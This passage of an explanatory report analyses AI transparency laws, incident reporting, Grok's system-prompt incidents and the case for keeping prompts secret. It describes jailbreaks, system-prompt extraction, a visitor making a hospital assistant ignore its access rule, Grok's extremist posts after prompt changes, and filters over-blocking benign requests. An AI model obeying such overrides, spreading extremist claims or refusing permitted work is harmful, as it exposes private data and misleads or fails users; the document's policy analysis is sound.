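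California and Illinois can each fine a company that doesn't publish a required document or follow its own framework. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would be $300 million. Only the state attorneys general can seek these fines, and the Illinois law expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

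### False positives, jailbreaks and hidden limits under the state laws

Neither state requires a company to measure or publish false positives. A developer could block half of all chemistry questions and still comply fully, as long as its framework didn't promise otherwise. An auditor in Illinois would have no reason to count the students whose questions the developer had blocked.

Most jailbreaks also fall outside the duty to report incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, but a successful jailbreak doesn't count as one by itself. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control or interference with a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 involved no known harm, so Anthropic would not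 have had to report it to either state.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore couldn't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer, which is the kind of comparison Anthropic made between Amazon's results and those of weaker models. It would have to point to something like a textbook or an ordinary software tool.

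The laws partly cover hidden interventions. A large developer that secretly filtered requests about biological weapons would have to describe its general approach to such safeguards in its framework, but it would not have to tell users when the filter acted. Fable 5's hidden limits are a harder case because Anthropic introduced them to avoid speeding up AI development, which isn't one of the harms in the definition. They might still count as a restriction on use that belongs in the report published with the model. Anthropic had disclosed them in its system card, so it probably met California's requirement even before it agreed to notify users.

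Both laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company could violate this rule by claiming that nobody had broken its weapons filter when it knew of a universal jailbreak. The rule wouldn't clearly cover a false claim that a model's answers hadn't got worse, because poor answers aren't a catastrophic risk. Users misled about answer quality would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

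### Grok's prompts, before and after publication

Some companies disclose more than any of these rules require. xAI began doing so after 14 May 2025, when its chatbot Grok started answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt early that morning without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten the review of changes, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

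Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The published prompt showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line after the posts.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to the code "upstream" of the Grok bot. It said old instructions had made Grok imitate the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. One of those instructions was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

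Publication let outsiders identify a line in the prompt as a plausible cause, but to confirm it they would have needed to run the live bot with and without that line, on the same posts and with the same surrounding code. Zheng and colleagues could run this kind of experiment on Mistral's safety prompt because they had the models.

Publishing prompts is also a weak defence against another incident like the one in May. Someone who changes the live prompt without permission may not update the public copy, which would then look normal while the bot misbehaved. Stricter review addresses unauthorised changes more directly. Publication is more useful against changes the company makes on purpose, because critics can read them and object, although in July nobody stopped the change in time.

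A coalition of civil society groups later cited these incidents when it warned the budget office that buying Grok would break the neutrality order. It pointed to Grok's "white genocide" answers and to others that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. The writer who described the warning in Lawfare belongs to an organisation in the coalition and is arguing for one side, but the examples are relevant to a rule that requires historical accuracy.

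An agency considering Grok could read the prompts on GitHub without relying on the memorandum. It would learn more by asking who can change them and how soon xAI would report a change. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a seller adds features, but a one-line edit to a prompt might not count as one.

### What a published prompt leaves out

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for the Claude app and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them. In its July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and excludes this from the jailbreaks it wants to prevent.

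These prompts cover only part of what happens to a request. They leave out the wording of reminders inserted later. The administrator also couldn't learn from them what score a filter had given her message, or whether her account was under stricter filters than other people's.

Anthropic partly fills this gap with its published list of cybersecurity categories, where it says that any blocks of benign uses, such as analysing malware, are likely to be false positives. The administrator could quote that sentence in a complaint, so it is more useful to her than many pages of system prompt. But the list describes Anthropic's intentions and gives no error rates, and Anthropic warns that the filters may change. Anthropic also notes that separate filters, which the list doesn't describe, block some related subjects, such as certain kinds of fraud.

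A published prompt for a consumer app may also reveal little about other products built on the same model. The software firm can keep the hospital assistant's prompt private even if the model's developer publishes all of its own prompts. Anthropic couldn't publish the firm's prompt without disclosing a customer's work.

### Whether a prompt should stay secret

Companies have a security reason to keep safety instructions private. An attacker who has read a preamble knows which arguments it covers and can write a request that avoids them. The attacker then makes fewer of the failed attempts that providers look for when deciding which accounts to investigate. A published prompt can also reveal that other safeguards exist, as the names of Claude's reminders do.

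OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks in language model applications includes the leaking of system prompts. OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It also advises them to keep passwords out of the prompt and enforce important limits in software outside the model.

Suppose the hospital's assistant can search patient records, and only an instruction in its prompt restricts them to doctors. A visitor who gets the model to ignore that instruction can read the records, even if the prompt is secret. If the database also checks each person's permissions, the visitor can't read them even with a copy of the whole prompt. Keeping the prompt secret might delay an attacker when there is no such check, but the hospital should add the check to the database.

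OWASP's advice to assume that a prompt will leak weakens the claim that publishing prompts would be dangerous, because a safeguard that fails once people know its wording was already unreliable. Users can often get a model to repeat its instructions, so secrecy may hide a prompt from honest customers more effectively than from determined attackers. The advice doesn't settle whether companies should publish their prompts, since a developer can follow it and still prefer not to.

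The case for secrecy is stronger for a filter's threshold and training examples. A threshold isn't in the text the model reads, so nobody can extract it by asking the model. Knowing it would help anyone practising on a private copy of the filter. A provider can still publish the categories a filter covers and its measured false-positive rate without revealing to attackers how to word a request. Anthropic has published categories and refusal rates for its weapons classifiers.
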